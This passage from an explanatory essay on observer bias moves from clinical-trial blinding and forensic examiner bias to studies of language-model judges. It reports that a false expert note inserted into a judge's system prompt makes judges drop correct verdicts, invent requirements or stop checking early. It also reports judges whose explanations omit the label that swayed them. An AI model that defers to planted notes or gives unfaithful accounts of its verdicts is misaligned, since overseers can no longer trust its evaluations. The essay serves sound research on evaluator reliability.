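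A year later, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, compared blinded and unblinded assessors on outcomes scored on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. This is closer to marking a picture out of ten. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors found a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). That exaggerates the blinded estimate by 68%, with a very wide interval of 14% to 230%.

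Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, studied trials that measured the time until an event, such as a relapse. They used the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups. In seven trials of new treatments against ordinary comparisons, the unblinded hazard ratio was 0.73 times the blinded one (0.57 to 0.93), an exaggeration of 27%. In four other trials, the bias ran in the opposite direction, and the unblinded hazard ratio was 1.33 times the blinded one (0.98 to 1.82). All four compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug for a viral eye infection, and the unblinded assessors tended to favour the older, intravenous form.

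The reversal suggests that assessors favour whatever they expect to work, which need not be the new treatment. But the result depends heavily on separating the four trials from the seven. All eleven together give 0.88, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.12, which includes 1 (no bias). The reviewers thought this average misleading because it mixes biases in opposite directions. That seems right, although the interval for the four reversed trials only just includes 1, and with so few trials the reversal could partly be chance.

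The design also has a weakness, because the two assessors often differed in more than what they knew. In a trial of fillers for facial wrinkles, three investigators scored photographs without knowing the treatment, while the doctor who had given the injections looked at the patient in person. The doctor's scores implied a benefit of 1.57 standard deviations, and the investigators' scores implied 0.47. Hope may explain some of that gap, but some may arise because wrinkles look different in a photograph. The 2012 review checked for five such complications and found at least one in every trial, though they did not clearly affect the results. This check was also blinded, since the colleagues who scored the trials for complications worked from copies with the results of the comparison blanked out.

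### Why a comparison across trials found nothing

The largest study of the question found no average effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, compared trials that used blinding with trials that did not. It drew on 142 meta-analyses, each of which combined several trials of the same medical question. For blinding of assessors with subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), based on 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses. If assessors' hopes were influencing their judgments, one would expect the effect to grow as outcomes became more subjective, but it did not. Hróbjartsson was the senior author of this study as well, and the team wrote that the result surprised them.

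The two results are closer than they look. The interval in the 2012 review extends up to 0.96, and the MetaBLIND interval extends down to 0.86, so a true average of about 0.9 would fit both.

They also measure different things. The reviews of paired assessors measure how the verdict on a patient changes when the assessor knows the treatment. MetaBLIND compares the benefits reported by trials with and without blinding, and those trials may differ in other ways. Suppose that unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit by 20%, which gives a ratio of 0.80. Suppose also that unblinded trials tend to be looser, everyday studies in which patients often forget their pills, so the treatment really does less good and the ratio rises by a factor of 1.25. The combined ratio is then 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00, and the comparison shows no bias. These figures are invented, but Moustgaard and colleagues suggest this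 mechanism. They also point out that flaws in trials would more often make blinding look more important than it is, so we can't assume that the two errors cancelled out.

Errors in sorting the trials would also hide an effect. The researchers often had to infer from a published report whether anyone was blinded, and side effects may reveal who took the drug in a trial that started out blinded. An average over many trials also includes many assessors with no stake in the result. Trials that use two kinds of assessor may do so because somebody already suspected a problem.

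Later syntheses mostly find some bias but disagree about its size. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) had already shown the same split between the two kinds of comparison. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled the two kinds separately. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 41 studies and rated the evidence for bias in subjective outcomes as high-certainty.

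| Synthesis | What it pooled on assessors | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Page and colleagues | Comparisons between trials, subjective and objective outcomes together | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Comparisons between trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Comparisons within trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Wang and colleagues | Subjective outcomes | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

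These reviews draw on some of the same studies, so they aren't separate confirmations. *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, is more useful. It updates the paired design and covers 66 trials and 9,451 patients. Its average is 0.71, an exaggeration of 29%, so the original finding has held up with about three times as many trials.

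Knowing which treatment a patient received probably biases assessments that call for judgment. The size of the bias in any one trial is unpredictable, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their 36% average as a correction factor. Using it to correct people's grades of AI-generated images would make even less sense.

### Fingerprints and DNA

The problem forensic examiners face is closer to grading against a request. They have to decide whether a trace from a crime scene, often smudged or partial, matches a clear sample from a suspect. They may also have heard that the suspect confessed.

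In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded in 2006 that examiners had found some real similarities, then begun to see further details in the smudged print that Mayfield's clear one suggested.

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested five experienced fingerprint examiners on pairs of prints that each had judged to be a match in ordinary casework about five years earlier. A colleague showed each examiner their old pair and said it was the mistaken Madrid match. The examiners were told to ignore this and judge the prints for themselves. Three now said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one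 kept the original verdict.

Five people is a tiny sample, and nobody re-judged an old pair without the story, so we don't know how often these examiners would have contradicted themselves anyway. In a larger 2012 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, examiners who repeated a comparison after some months reached the same verdict on about 89% of their earlier matches. If each of Dror's five had an 11% chance of changing their verdict without the story, the chance that at least four would do so is less than one in a thousand. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless these prints were much harder to compare than Ulery's.

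A more serious objection is that the story, if true, was extremely strong evidence. An examiner who believes that a pair is a famous false match has an excellent reason to say the prints don't match, whatever the ridges look like. The experiment can't show whether the examiners saw the prints differently or deferred to what they had been told.

In a follow-up, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton tried milder hints, such as telling examiners that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Six examiners each re-judged eight of their old pairs, four with a hint and four without. They changed 4 of 24 verdicts with a hint and 2 of 24 without. This result is much weaker, and a difference of two verdicts could easily be chance.

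For *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), Dror and Greg Hampikian used DNA from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. The sample contained DNA from several people, which made it hard to tell whose was present. One of the accused had testified against the others in return for a lighter sentence. The original analysts knew about the case and concluded that one suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the case. One agreed with the original conclusion, four called the evidence inconclusive, and twelve excluded the suspect.

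The result is striking, but it comes from a single case, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in training or laboratory rules as well as in what they knew. The study had no second group of analysts who were told the context for comparison. It shows most clearly that qualified people disagree about such mixtures even when none of them knows the context, which means that context could have a large effect.

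The wider literature is more convincing than either famous study. In *Cognitive Bias Research in Forensic Science* (2019), Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko reviewed 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines. Information about the suspect or the crime influenced examiners' conclusions in 9 of the 11 studies that tested it, and knowing an earlier verdict influenced them in all 4 studies that tested for that effect.

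### Which information belongs to the task

It is a bad idea for an examiner to take a confession into account, because the court will hear about the confession separately and will then count it twice. This holds even though a confession may be evidence of guilt, and an examiner who considers it may be right more often.

Suppose that a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 10, and that a fingerprint match, taken alone, multiplies them by 20. If the two are independent, together they should multiply the odds by 200. But if the confession influenced the examiner's report, so that the print alone now seems to multiply the odds by 200, a jury that adds the confession will multiply them by 2,000. The jury cannot correct for this because it doesn't know what the examiner took into account.

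In 2015, the US National Commission on Forensic Science defined information as task-relevant if a competent analyst needs it to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence by an accepted method. Anything else is task-irrelevant, even if it strongly suggests the suspect is guilty. For example, a fingerprint examiner needs to know that a print came from a curved bottle, because the curve distorts the ridges, but doesn't need to know about the suspect's confession or criminal record, or that a colleague has already declared a match.

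Irrelevant information is easy to deal with in principle, since someone else can withhold it from the examiner. The suspect's print is harder to deal with because the examiner needs to see it to make the comparison. Yet the Mayfield case shows that a clear print can bias the reading of a smudged one by suggesting details in it.

### Seeing things in the right order

Linear sequential unmasking guards against bias by controlling when a forensic examiner sees each item of evidence. Dror and colleagues set it out in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), building on an earlier proposal for DNA. The examiner begins with only the trace from the crime scene. She marks the details she can make out, notes how sure she is of each, and files the record before she sees the suspect's print and compares the two.

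If the comparison makes her notice something she missed in the trace, she may go back and add it. But she has to log that she made the change after seeing the suspect's print, and the original record stays as it was. A reader of the file can then see how much of the match rests on details she found unaided. If she marked eight details beforehand and six more afterwards, and all six agree with the suspect's print, the reader has good reason to be suspicious. Dror and colleagues also want limits on such changes, so that she cannot freely revise a detail she was sure about.

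Ruth wrote down the right answer before she ran the code, which guarded against reinterpreting the request afterward. The fingerprint examiner guards against a different error, misreading the artifact, by recording what the evidence looks like before she sees what it is supposed to match.

The procedure requires someone other than the examiner to hold the file and release it in stages, which is awkward in a small laboratory. The examiner's first reading, made without help, can also be wrong, and she may be reluctant to change it once she has committed to it. The case for the procedure rests more on evidence that context causes bias than on trials showing that the procedure reduces wrong matches.

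In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to tasks that don't involve comparing two samples, such as examining a crime scene. They suggest that examiners start with the evidence itself, then take in other information in an order based on how relevant and objective it is and how likely it is to bias them.

### Blind to what?

"Blind" can mean several things, and an evaluation that is blind in one respect may not be in another.

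| Blind to | What the evaluator doesn't know | In the fox example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Who or what produced the artifact | Whether an illustrator or an image model drew the fox |
| The condition | Which side of an experiment the artifact belongs to | Whether the picture comes from before or after a change in training |
| The expected result | What the artifact should turn out to be, or what verdict to expect | That the picture should show a fox |

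Pfungst's best questioners were blind to the expected result, because they didn't know what number Hans should reach. Assessors in a blinded trial are blind to the condition. They usually know that the researchers hope the drug works, but they can't favour the treated patients because they don't know who those patients are. Rosenthal and Fode's students knew both the supposed condition of their rats and the expected result.

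Hiding a model's name from a judge conceals only which model made the output. If the experiment simply compares models, this also conceals the experimental condition. But a developer comparing two versions of a model under the same name would have to hide the version too, and neither step hides what the output is supposed to be.

In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out 178 requests from users of a platform for scientific work, and three judging models scored all 1,602 results. To hide which model produced each result, the researchers removed the names of models and companies from the text and replaced folder names with codes. They even withheld the cost per token (the small chunk of text by which companies charge), because the price could reveal the maker. Each judge received the user's request, the final answer, a summary of the steps taken, and access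 to the files the model had produced.

The researchers could not remove writing style, so they measured whether the two judges that were also contestants favoured their own work. For each, they calculated how much higher its average score for itself was than its average score for the other models, then subtracted the same difference in the other judges' scores. This allows for a judge that is strict with everyone and for a model that really is better. Grok 4.5 favoured itself by only 0.11 points out of 10, and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.83, about twice the gap between the top two models in the final ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised its own style, or it may just value the qualities that its own work tends to have, a preference that hiding names does not remove.

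The judges knew the expected result, which was hard to avoid because they had to decide whether each model had done what the user asked. Brueckner and colleagues did not test how reading the request affected the scores. The three judges ranked the nine models in almost the same order, but this doesn't rule out bias, because all three had read the same requests and could have mistaken the same poor analyses for good ones as a result.

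## Do language-model judges favour the verdict they are led to expect?

Brown and colleagues found that false information about a task often sways agentic judges, even though these judges can open the files and run the tests themselves. Their judges assessed finished tasks with and without a note reporting an expert's confident verdict. When the note was false, the most susceptible judge abandoned nearly four in ten of the verdicts it had got right without the note.

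### A false note from an expert

In the control arm, a judge received the full record of another agent's task, along with tools for inspecting the result, and assessed it three times. The researchers took the majority verdict. In the cued arm, the same judge assessed the same task three more times with one extra sentence in its system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions. This sentence always contradicted the majority verdict from the control arm. If the judge had passed the run, the researchers told it that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident that it left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed the run, they told it that the expert was confident that the run met them all.

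The tasks came from five datasets. In three, all parts of the AJ-Bench benchmark, agents had to reorganise files, change a database or answer questions by searching the web. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 they had to work at a command line, and in SWE-Bench Verified they had to fix bugs in real software projects. Each dataset includes an automatic check of whether the task succeeded, which supplied the ground truth. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

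Brown and colleagues count a flip as harmful only if the judge was right without the note. If the judge was wrong without it, the note happened to be true, and following it corrected the verdict, whatever the judge's reasons. A flip rate that combined the two cases would obscure how often the note turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

| Judge | Right without the note | Of those, flipped | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy if only false notes appear |
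|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

The four judges were about equally accurate without notes. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of them, so a developer choosing on that basis would have picked it, but it became the least accurate once it read false notes.

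The rates also varied greatly between datasets. Qwen3-235B flipped 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database tasks (77%), while Sonnet 4.6 flipped only 3% on bug fixes. Sonnet may have flipped so few because it had also written those bug fixes. Its flip rate across the other datasets is 20%.

In a much weaker note, a reviewer admitted to having only skimmed the run and thought the agent might not have finished. This note still flipped 11% of correct verdicts, averaged over every pairing of judge and dataset, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Counting all verdicts together, the figures are 8% and 26%.

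Some of these flips would probably have happened without a note. Judges' verdicts vary a little between runs, and a two-to-one majority can easily reverse on a second try. Brown and colleagues report no second set of runs without a note, so their experiment lacks the same control as the fingerprint study in which nobody re-judged an old pair without the misleading story. But chance should flip about as many verdicts under one note as under the other. The 18-point difference between the two notes must therefore come mostly from their content, though it is hard to say how much of the 8% does.

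### What made the note persuasive

The researchers needed a finer measure than pass or fail to find out which features of a note mattered. They gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of seven or nine kinds of error and asked it to tick the ones that each failed run contained. Then they added a note that named every error on the list and measured what share of the previously unticked boxes the judge ticked. For example, a judge that ticks two of twelve boxes without the note and eight with it has ticked six of the remaining ten, or 60%.

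| Feature of the note | Most effective version | Least effective version |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The run contains these errors: 65% | Someone flagged these errors and they need checking: 22% |
| Source | A domain expert: 80% | An earlier LLM judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62% | "Possibly": 22% |

A flat assertion with no source produced 62%, more than the same assertion attributed to an automated checker. So the judge didn't need an authority, although attributing the assertion to an expert raised the figure.

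These error labels have no ground truth, so the figures measure how much the judge changed its answers but not how often those changes were wrong. A judge that looks again for particular errors may find some it had missed, which could account for much of the 22%. It is much harder to believe that the runs really contained four fifths of the errors Sonnet had left unticked. This part of the study also used only one model.

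The note's position also mattered. The most effective note led the judge to tick 77% of the remaining boxes when placed in the system prompt, 66% in a user message at the end of the record, and 43% as an ordinary line of the record. The judge may have been treating the note partly as an instruction from the developer.

Returning to pass-or-fail verdicts, Brown and colleagues compared notes that pushed towards failure with notes that pushed towards success.

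| Tasks | Correct passes that became fails | Correct fails that became passes |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 61% | 34% |
| Web search | 53% | 14% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Bug fixing | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure did more harm than a false claim of success. This may be partly because a claim of failure takes more checking to refute, though the experiment doesn't test this. A judge has to check every requirement, including any it may have overlooked, to refute the claim that a run left something undone, but needs to find only one clear failure to refute the claim that the run met them all. Bug fixing may be an exception because the agents had usually run tests that passed, so a judge that expected success could find support for it in the record.

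An expectation can therefore make a judge harsher as well as more lenient. If the agent had drawn a recognisable fox, a note that it hadn't could lead the judge to reject the picture.

### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types. In one type, over-trust, the judge runs much the same checks as before, reaches the same conclusion, and then reverses its verdict to match the note. For example, one agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted all 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then wrote that it would defer to the expert and marked the run as a failure.

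Fabrication (the paper calls it hallucination) means inventing a fact or a requirement to support the note. In one case, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place, but failed the run because it concluded that the official checker was probably looking at a different folder.

In under-investigation, the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. One task was to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but the agent made up a 12-row table and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the real employees, and scored the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was complete, it made 11 calls, never looked at the real tables, and scored the work 95%.

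The researchers assigned the types by a majority vote of three models, which were given the records of both the cued and the uncued judgment and the correct outcome. Over-trust made up 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's. The two open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly over the three types.

In most of the cued runs where the Claude judges flipped, the judge had already found the decisive evidence and written down what it meant. More tools or more time would not have helped a judge that had counted all 200 records. This is the main reason to think the failure is deference rather than a lack of evidence.

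The two Claude judges also flipped slightly more often when they took more turns over a task, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23. For the other two judges, the correlation was negative. These results don't show that taking more turns makes Claude more suggestible, because nobody assigned the number of turns. Hard tasks probably take more turns and leave more room for doubt, and a judge may also work longer because its findings conflict with the note.

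"Over-trust" covers more than open deference. In one web-search task, an agent had to identify five East Asian string instruments in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It called one a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is a kind of huqin. The judge looked up the same pages and found the same fact with and without the note. It passed the answer in two of three attempts without the note, reasoning that an erhu is a huqin, but failed it in all three attempts with the note because the name was not the museum's.

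In the second judgment, the judge interpreted "correctly identify" more strictly and didn't appeal to the expert, much as Tom chose a convenient reading of "second largest" after seeing the code return 5. The classifiers were told to label such cases over-trust because the judge had the evidence and reinterpreted it. The 67–75% figure is therefore good evidence that the judges had the information they needed, but weaker evidence that they knowingly deferred.

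#### Can models classify these failures?

Three people, working separately and without seeing the models' answers, classified all 97 harmful flips in the sample that concerned plain success or failure. By majority, they put 73% under over-trust, 18% under under-investigation and 9% under fabrication. The three models' joint answer matched the human majority on 74% of the flips, barely more than the 73% that a classifier would have matched by always answering "over-trust".

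Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.53 between the models and the people, and ranged from 0.57 to 0.70 between pairs of people. One of the three models, DeepSeek-R1, did no better than chance, and Opus 4.7 alone did slightly better than the models' vote.

The models' main error was reporting too much fabrication, with 26 cases to the people's nine. This casts doubt on a secondary finding of the paper, that judges fabricate most when success is easy to check, because that finding relies on the same kind of verdict. It doesn't weaken the main result, since the people found over-trust even more often than the models did.

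The classifiers were also led to expect bias, because their instructions described the job as auditing a judge for bias caused by the note. All three categories assumed that kind of failure, so there was no category for a flip that would have happened without the note. The people used the same definitions, so their agreement can't rule this problem out.

### Choosing tests in the number game

The judge that never counted the real employees had chosen its checks badly. To study this form of confirmation bias, Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a version of Wason's number task in which the model had to state a guess before every test. It had up to 45 rounds and succeeded if any guess was right.

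The researchers turned each guess into a small program and used it to check whether the next test fitted the guess (a confirming test) or broke it (a disconfirming one). A ratio of 0.5 means one disconfirming test for every two confirming ones. They count eleven models because they ran three of the eight both with and without long written reasoning before each answer. Each played 80 games.

| Model | Success, no long reasoning | Disconfirming to confirming | Success, long reasoning | Disconfirming to confirming |
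|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 0.37 | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | | | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | | | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 73% | 0.66 |

Every model proposed more confirming tests than disconfirming ones. Models with a higher ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests tended to succeed more often, and Jhaveri and colleagues take this to mean that confirmation bias holds models back. But long reasoning raised the success of all three Qwen3 models while their ratios fell sharply, so their improvement did not come from a greater tendency to test against their guesses.

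Klayman and Ha's point that confirming tests can also expose a wrong guess helps explain this. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules are generally too broad for this to happen, but their examples suggest otherwise. The numbers −9, 55, −71 fit four of their rules, including "all odd" and "at least one multiple of three". If the second is the hidden rule and the model guesses the first, it can test 5, 7, 11, which fits its guess. The answer is "no", because none of these is a multiple of three, which shows that the guess is wrong. Long reasoning may help a model pick such tests and draw the right conclusion from them.

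The ratio therefore measures style, and error only indirectly. The success rates are probably out of date, since the models are from 2024 and 2025. The game also differs from judging in that the expectation is the model's own guess. The game shows that models can test one-sidedly without anyone misleading them, and a judge might do the same if it read a request and formed a first impression that the work was fine.

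### Labels, and the reasons judges give

A label naming the maker of a work also changes its scores, even though, unlike an expert's note, it concerns only the work's origin and not the verdict. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients, such as characters or events, from a shared list of 200, and then scored one another's sets from 1 to 7. The ingredients were already written, so no judge could recognise its own prose.

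The researchers then told each judge that a set was either its own selection or another language model's. They used both true and false labels, on sets that the judge had scored about equally without a label. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The set's actual source made a difference of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores for unlabelled sets, six of them both raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label.

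Nobody knows the correct score for a list of story ingredients, but the experiment doesn't require one. The same set received different scores under the two labels, so the label must have affected at least one of the scores.

The researchers repeated the experiment with written research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Simple self-favouritism would not explain the lower feasibility score. Perhaps the label leads the judge to expect certain traits, such as originality and low feasibility, and the judge then finds them. That would be closer to confirmation bias than to self-favouritism, but we can't distinguish the two from this experiment.

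#### Do explanations mention the label?

If judges' explanations showed when a label had influenced a verdict, developers could discard the affected verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* tested whether the explanations of six older models did this. Each model chose the better of two answers to an everyday factual question, or the better of two short stories, and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached a label to each text, then swapped the labels and asked again. They recorded how much more often a judge chose a text with one label than with the other, and how often its reason mentioned the label.

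| Judge and texts | Labels | Shift in choices | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black or white author | −3 points | 46% |

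A candid judge would have to mention the label only when it decided the verdict. But if swapping the labels shifts choices by 71 points, it must have changed the verdict on at least 71% of the pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku never gave the date as a reason. The brief format may have left little room to mention the date, though it left room for other reasons.

The last row shows the opposite problem. The author's ethnicity appeared in nearly half of Qwen3-235B's explanations, although the label had almost no effect on its choices. An explanation can therefore omit a label that affected the choice or mention one that didn't, so anyone who searches explanations for signs of bias will miss some cases and wrongly flag others.

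Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked at whether the rest of an explanation changes with the label. They had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary and asked five small open models which was better. The texts stayed the same across four conditions: no labels, "language model" on one text and "traditional software" on the other, the same labels swapped, and an official-looking badge that carried no information.

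Explanations changed even when the verdict didn't, but it is hard to tell by how much. Tapwal and colleagues report values of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means that two explanations match in meaning, 0.5 that they are unrelated, and 1 that they are opposites. Two short comments that reach the same verdict on the same pair of summaries would then usually be closer to opposites than to unrelated texts. That is hard to believe, so the figures may reflect some quirk of the measurement.

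They also measured whether explanations took on the language of the labels, scoring each explanation 1 if its wording was closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it was closer to the other. The averages ran from about 0 to 0.43, where 0.5 would mean no leaning. So the explanations changed, but the evidence that they changed to suit the label is weak.

The evidence on verdicts is also mixed. With a plain prompt, one pairing of labels moved verdicts in the direction the researchers predicted, but the reverse pairing hardly moved them. In a further test, the judges gave verdicts under false labels, then received the true labels and judged again. They changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. These rates are high, but the two summaries were nearly equivalent, and a judge with no real basis for preferring either may respond to any correction as if its first choice was wrong.

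Brown and colleagues' judges were more open about what influenced them, and some wrote that they were deferring to the expert. They had room to reason at length, and an expert's verdict, unlike an author's age, looks like a respectable reason for a decision. But the judge that failed the erhu answer cited only the instrument's name. A reader who saw only that explanation could not tell that the same judge had accepted the name when it saw no note.

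### Could it be plain inability?

A judge that can't work out the answer to a hard question may choose the wrong one simply by mistake. If that answer happens to be its own, the judge appears to favour its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that researchers have often mistaken inability for self-preference.

They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and had it choose between its own answer and a better one. Then they replaced its own answer with a wrong answer from another model. Their measure of self-preference is

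P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

with the same question and the same better answer in both cases. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 35.5% on average, which looks like bias. But it gave other models' wrong answers about 35.2%, so it was just bad at telling right from wrong on those questions. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% and the others' about 43%. Much of that is inability too, but 19 points remain.

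Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons to this cause. The rest varied by model, and some of the larger models still clearly preferred their own answers. The study used older models, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5, and relied on other language models to decide which answer was better on open-ended tasks.

The story-ingredient experiment is consistent with them on judging without labels. Seven of its ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores, but the preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But inability can't explain why the same judge gives the same set a higher score when told that the set is its own.

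The objection has some force against the expert's note, despite the control arm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a judge's correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If it judged those tasks again with no note, it would get about half of them wrong, so 5% of its correct verdicts would flip by chance. The 8% rate after a half-hearted remark could therefore be largely chance. Chance could explain Opus's 38% only if more than three quarters of its correct verdicts were lucky guesses. Uncertainty may still make a judge easier to sway, and Brown and colleagues suspect that this is why the bug-fixing tasks, which come with tests that a judge can run, produced fewer flips than the file tasks.

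### Is it a mistake to trust an expert?

Someone who hears that a confident expert disagrees with them often ought to change their mind. Opus was right about 76% of the time without a note. Suppose it took such experts to be right 90% of the time, and to make their mistakes independently of its own. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds that it is the expert are

(0.90 × 0.24) : (0.10 × 0.76) ≈ 2.8 : 1

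so a judge that knew only these averages should defer. It couldn't know that the researchers had written every note to contradict it.

But a judge knows more than its average accuracy once it has examined the work. The judge that counted 200 customer records put its confidence in success at 99% when it saw no note. If that confidence was justified, the odds become

(0.90 × 0.01) : (0.10 × 0.99) = 1 : 11

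and it should keep its verdict. An expert would have to be right more than 99 times in 100 before deferring made sense. The note also gave no reasons and named no requirement that the run had missed, so the judge had nothing to set against its own count.

A reasonable judge would defer less when its own evidence was stronger. All four judges deferred more often when their own verdict had been wrong, which is some sign of this, but shaky verdicts would produce the same pattern by chance. In cases like the database task, deference is hard to defend. Deference also defeats the purpose of a second check, because a developer who sees the judge and the expert agree will count the expert's opinion twice, as a jury counts a confession twice when it has influenced the fingerprint examiner.

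### The same bias as in people?

In Nickerson's account, people who show confirmation bias don't realise they are doing it. A judge that writes "I defer to the expert's judgment" is deferring openly, which is closer to obedience. The note also has more effect in the system prompt, which suggests obedience too, because models are trained to follow the system prompt. People also defer to authorities, but psychologists don't usually call that confirmation bias.

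Other cases look much more like the human pattern. The judge that reread "correctly identify" behaved like the students who read their own expectations into the film of Hannah's test. The judge that stopped at the 12-row table searched one-sidedly, as many of Wason's students did. Judges that are swayed by a date and then praise the clarity of the writing resemble people who give sincere but mistaken reasons for their choices. But a model that leaves the date out of its explanation wasn't necessarily unaware of it, and "aware" may not be the right word for a model.

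Models and people may make these errors for different reasons. People protect beliefs they care about, and they get tired. A model may have learned to side with experts from text in which people usually defer to them, or from training that rewarded agreement. These experiments show a similar pattern of errors in both, but none examines what happens inside a model, so they don't show whether a similar process produces it.

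One further experiment would at least separate deference from biased interpretation. Researchers could take the findings a judge wrote after reading a false note, remove the verdict and every mention of the expert, and give them to a fresh judge. If the fresh judge reached the right verdict, the first one had read the evidence correctly and then deferred to the expert. If it repeated the error, the expectation had already affected what the first judge found or how it described it, and deleting the note from the file afterwards would not correct those findings.

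## How does knowing the request change the grading of code?

Code is useful for studying biased judgment because running a program often settles whether it is correct. Researchers can ask a model to judge a program by reading it, then compare the verdict with what the program does on test inputs. The tests may miss a fault, but their results don't depend on an author's name or a reassuring comment.

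A code reviewer usually sees more than the request and the code itself. The program contains comments, which may describe the task inaccurately, and a review tool may add the author's name or the result of an automated scan. The reviewer also has instructions, such as "check that this code meets the requirement" or "find the faults in this code". Any of these can create an expectation, so researchers have to vary them one at a time to find out which ones change the verdict.

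### Rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models that knew the request erred mostly by being too strict, whereas Tom was too lenient when he found a reading of "second largest" that suited the code. They used over 700 programming tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with a written requirement, a correct program and a faulty one. Five models read the requirement with one program at a time and, without running the program, said whether it met the requirement.

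Jin and Chen asked the question in three ways. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a brief reason. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, a specific explanation and a corrected program. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of faulty programs the model accepted, and the second is the percentage of correct programs it rejected.

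| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with reason | HumanEval, with reason and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with reason | MBPP, with reason and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 / 26 | 0 / 59 | 0 / 73 | 4 / 36 | 0 / 74 | near 0 / 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 26 | 7 / 23 | 5 / 34 | 10 / 35 | 11 / 35 | 8 / 40 |
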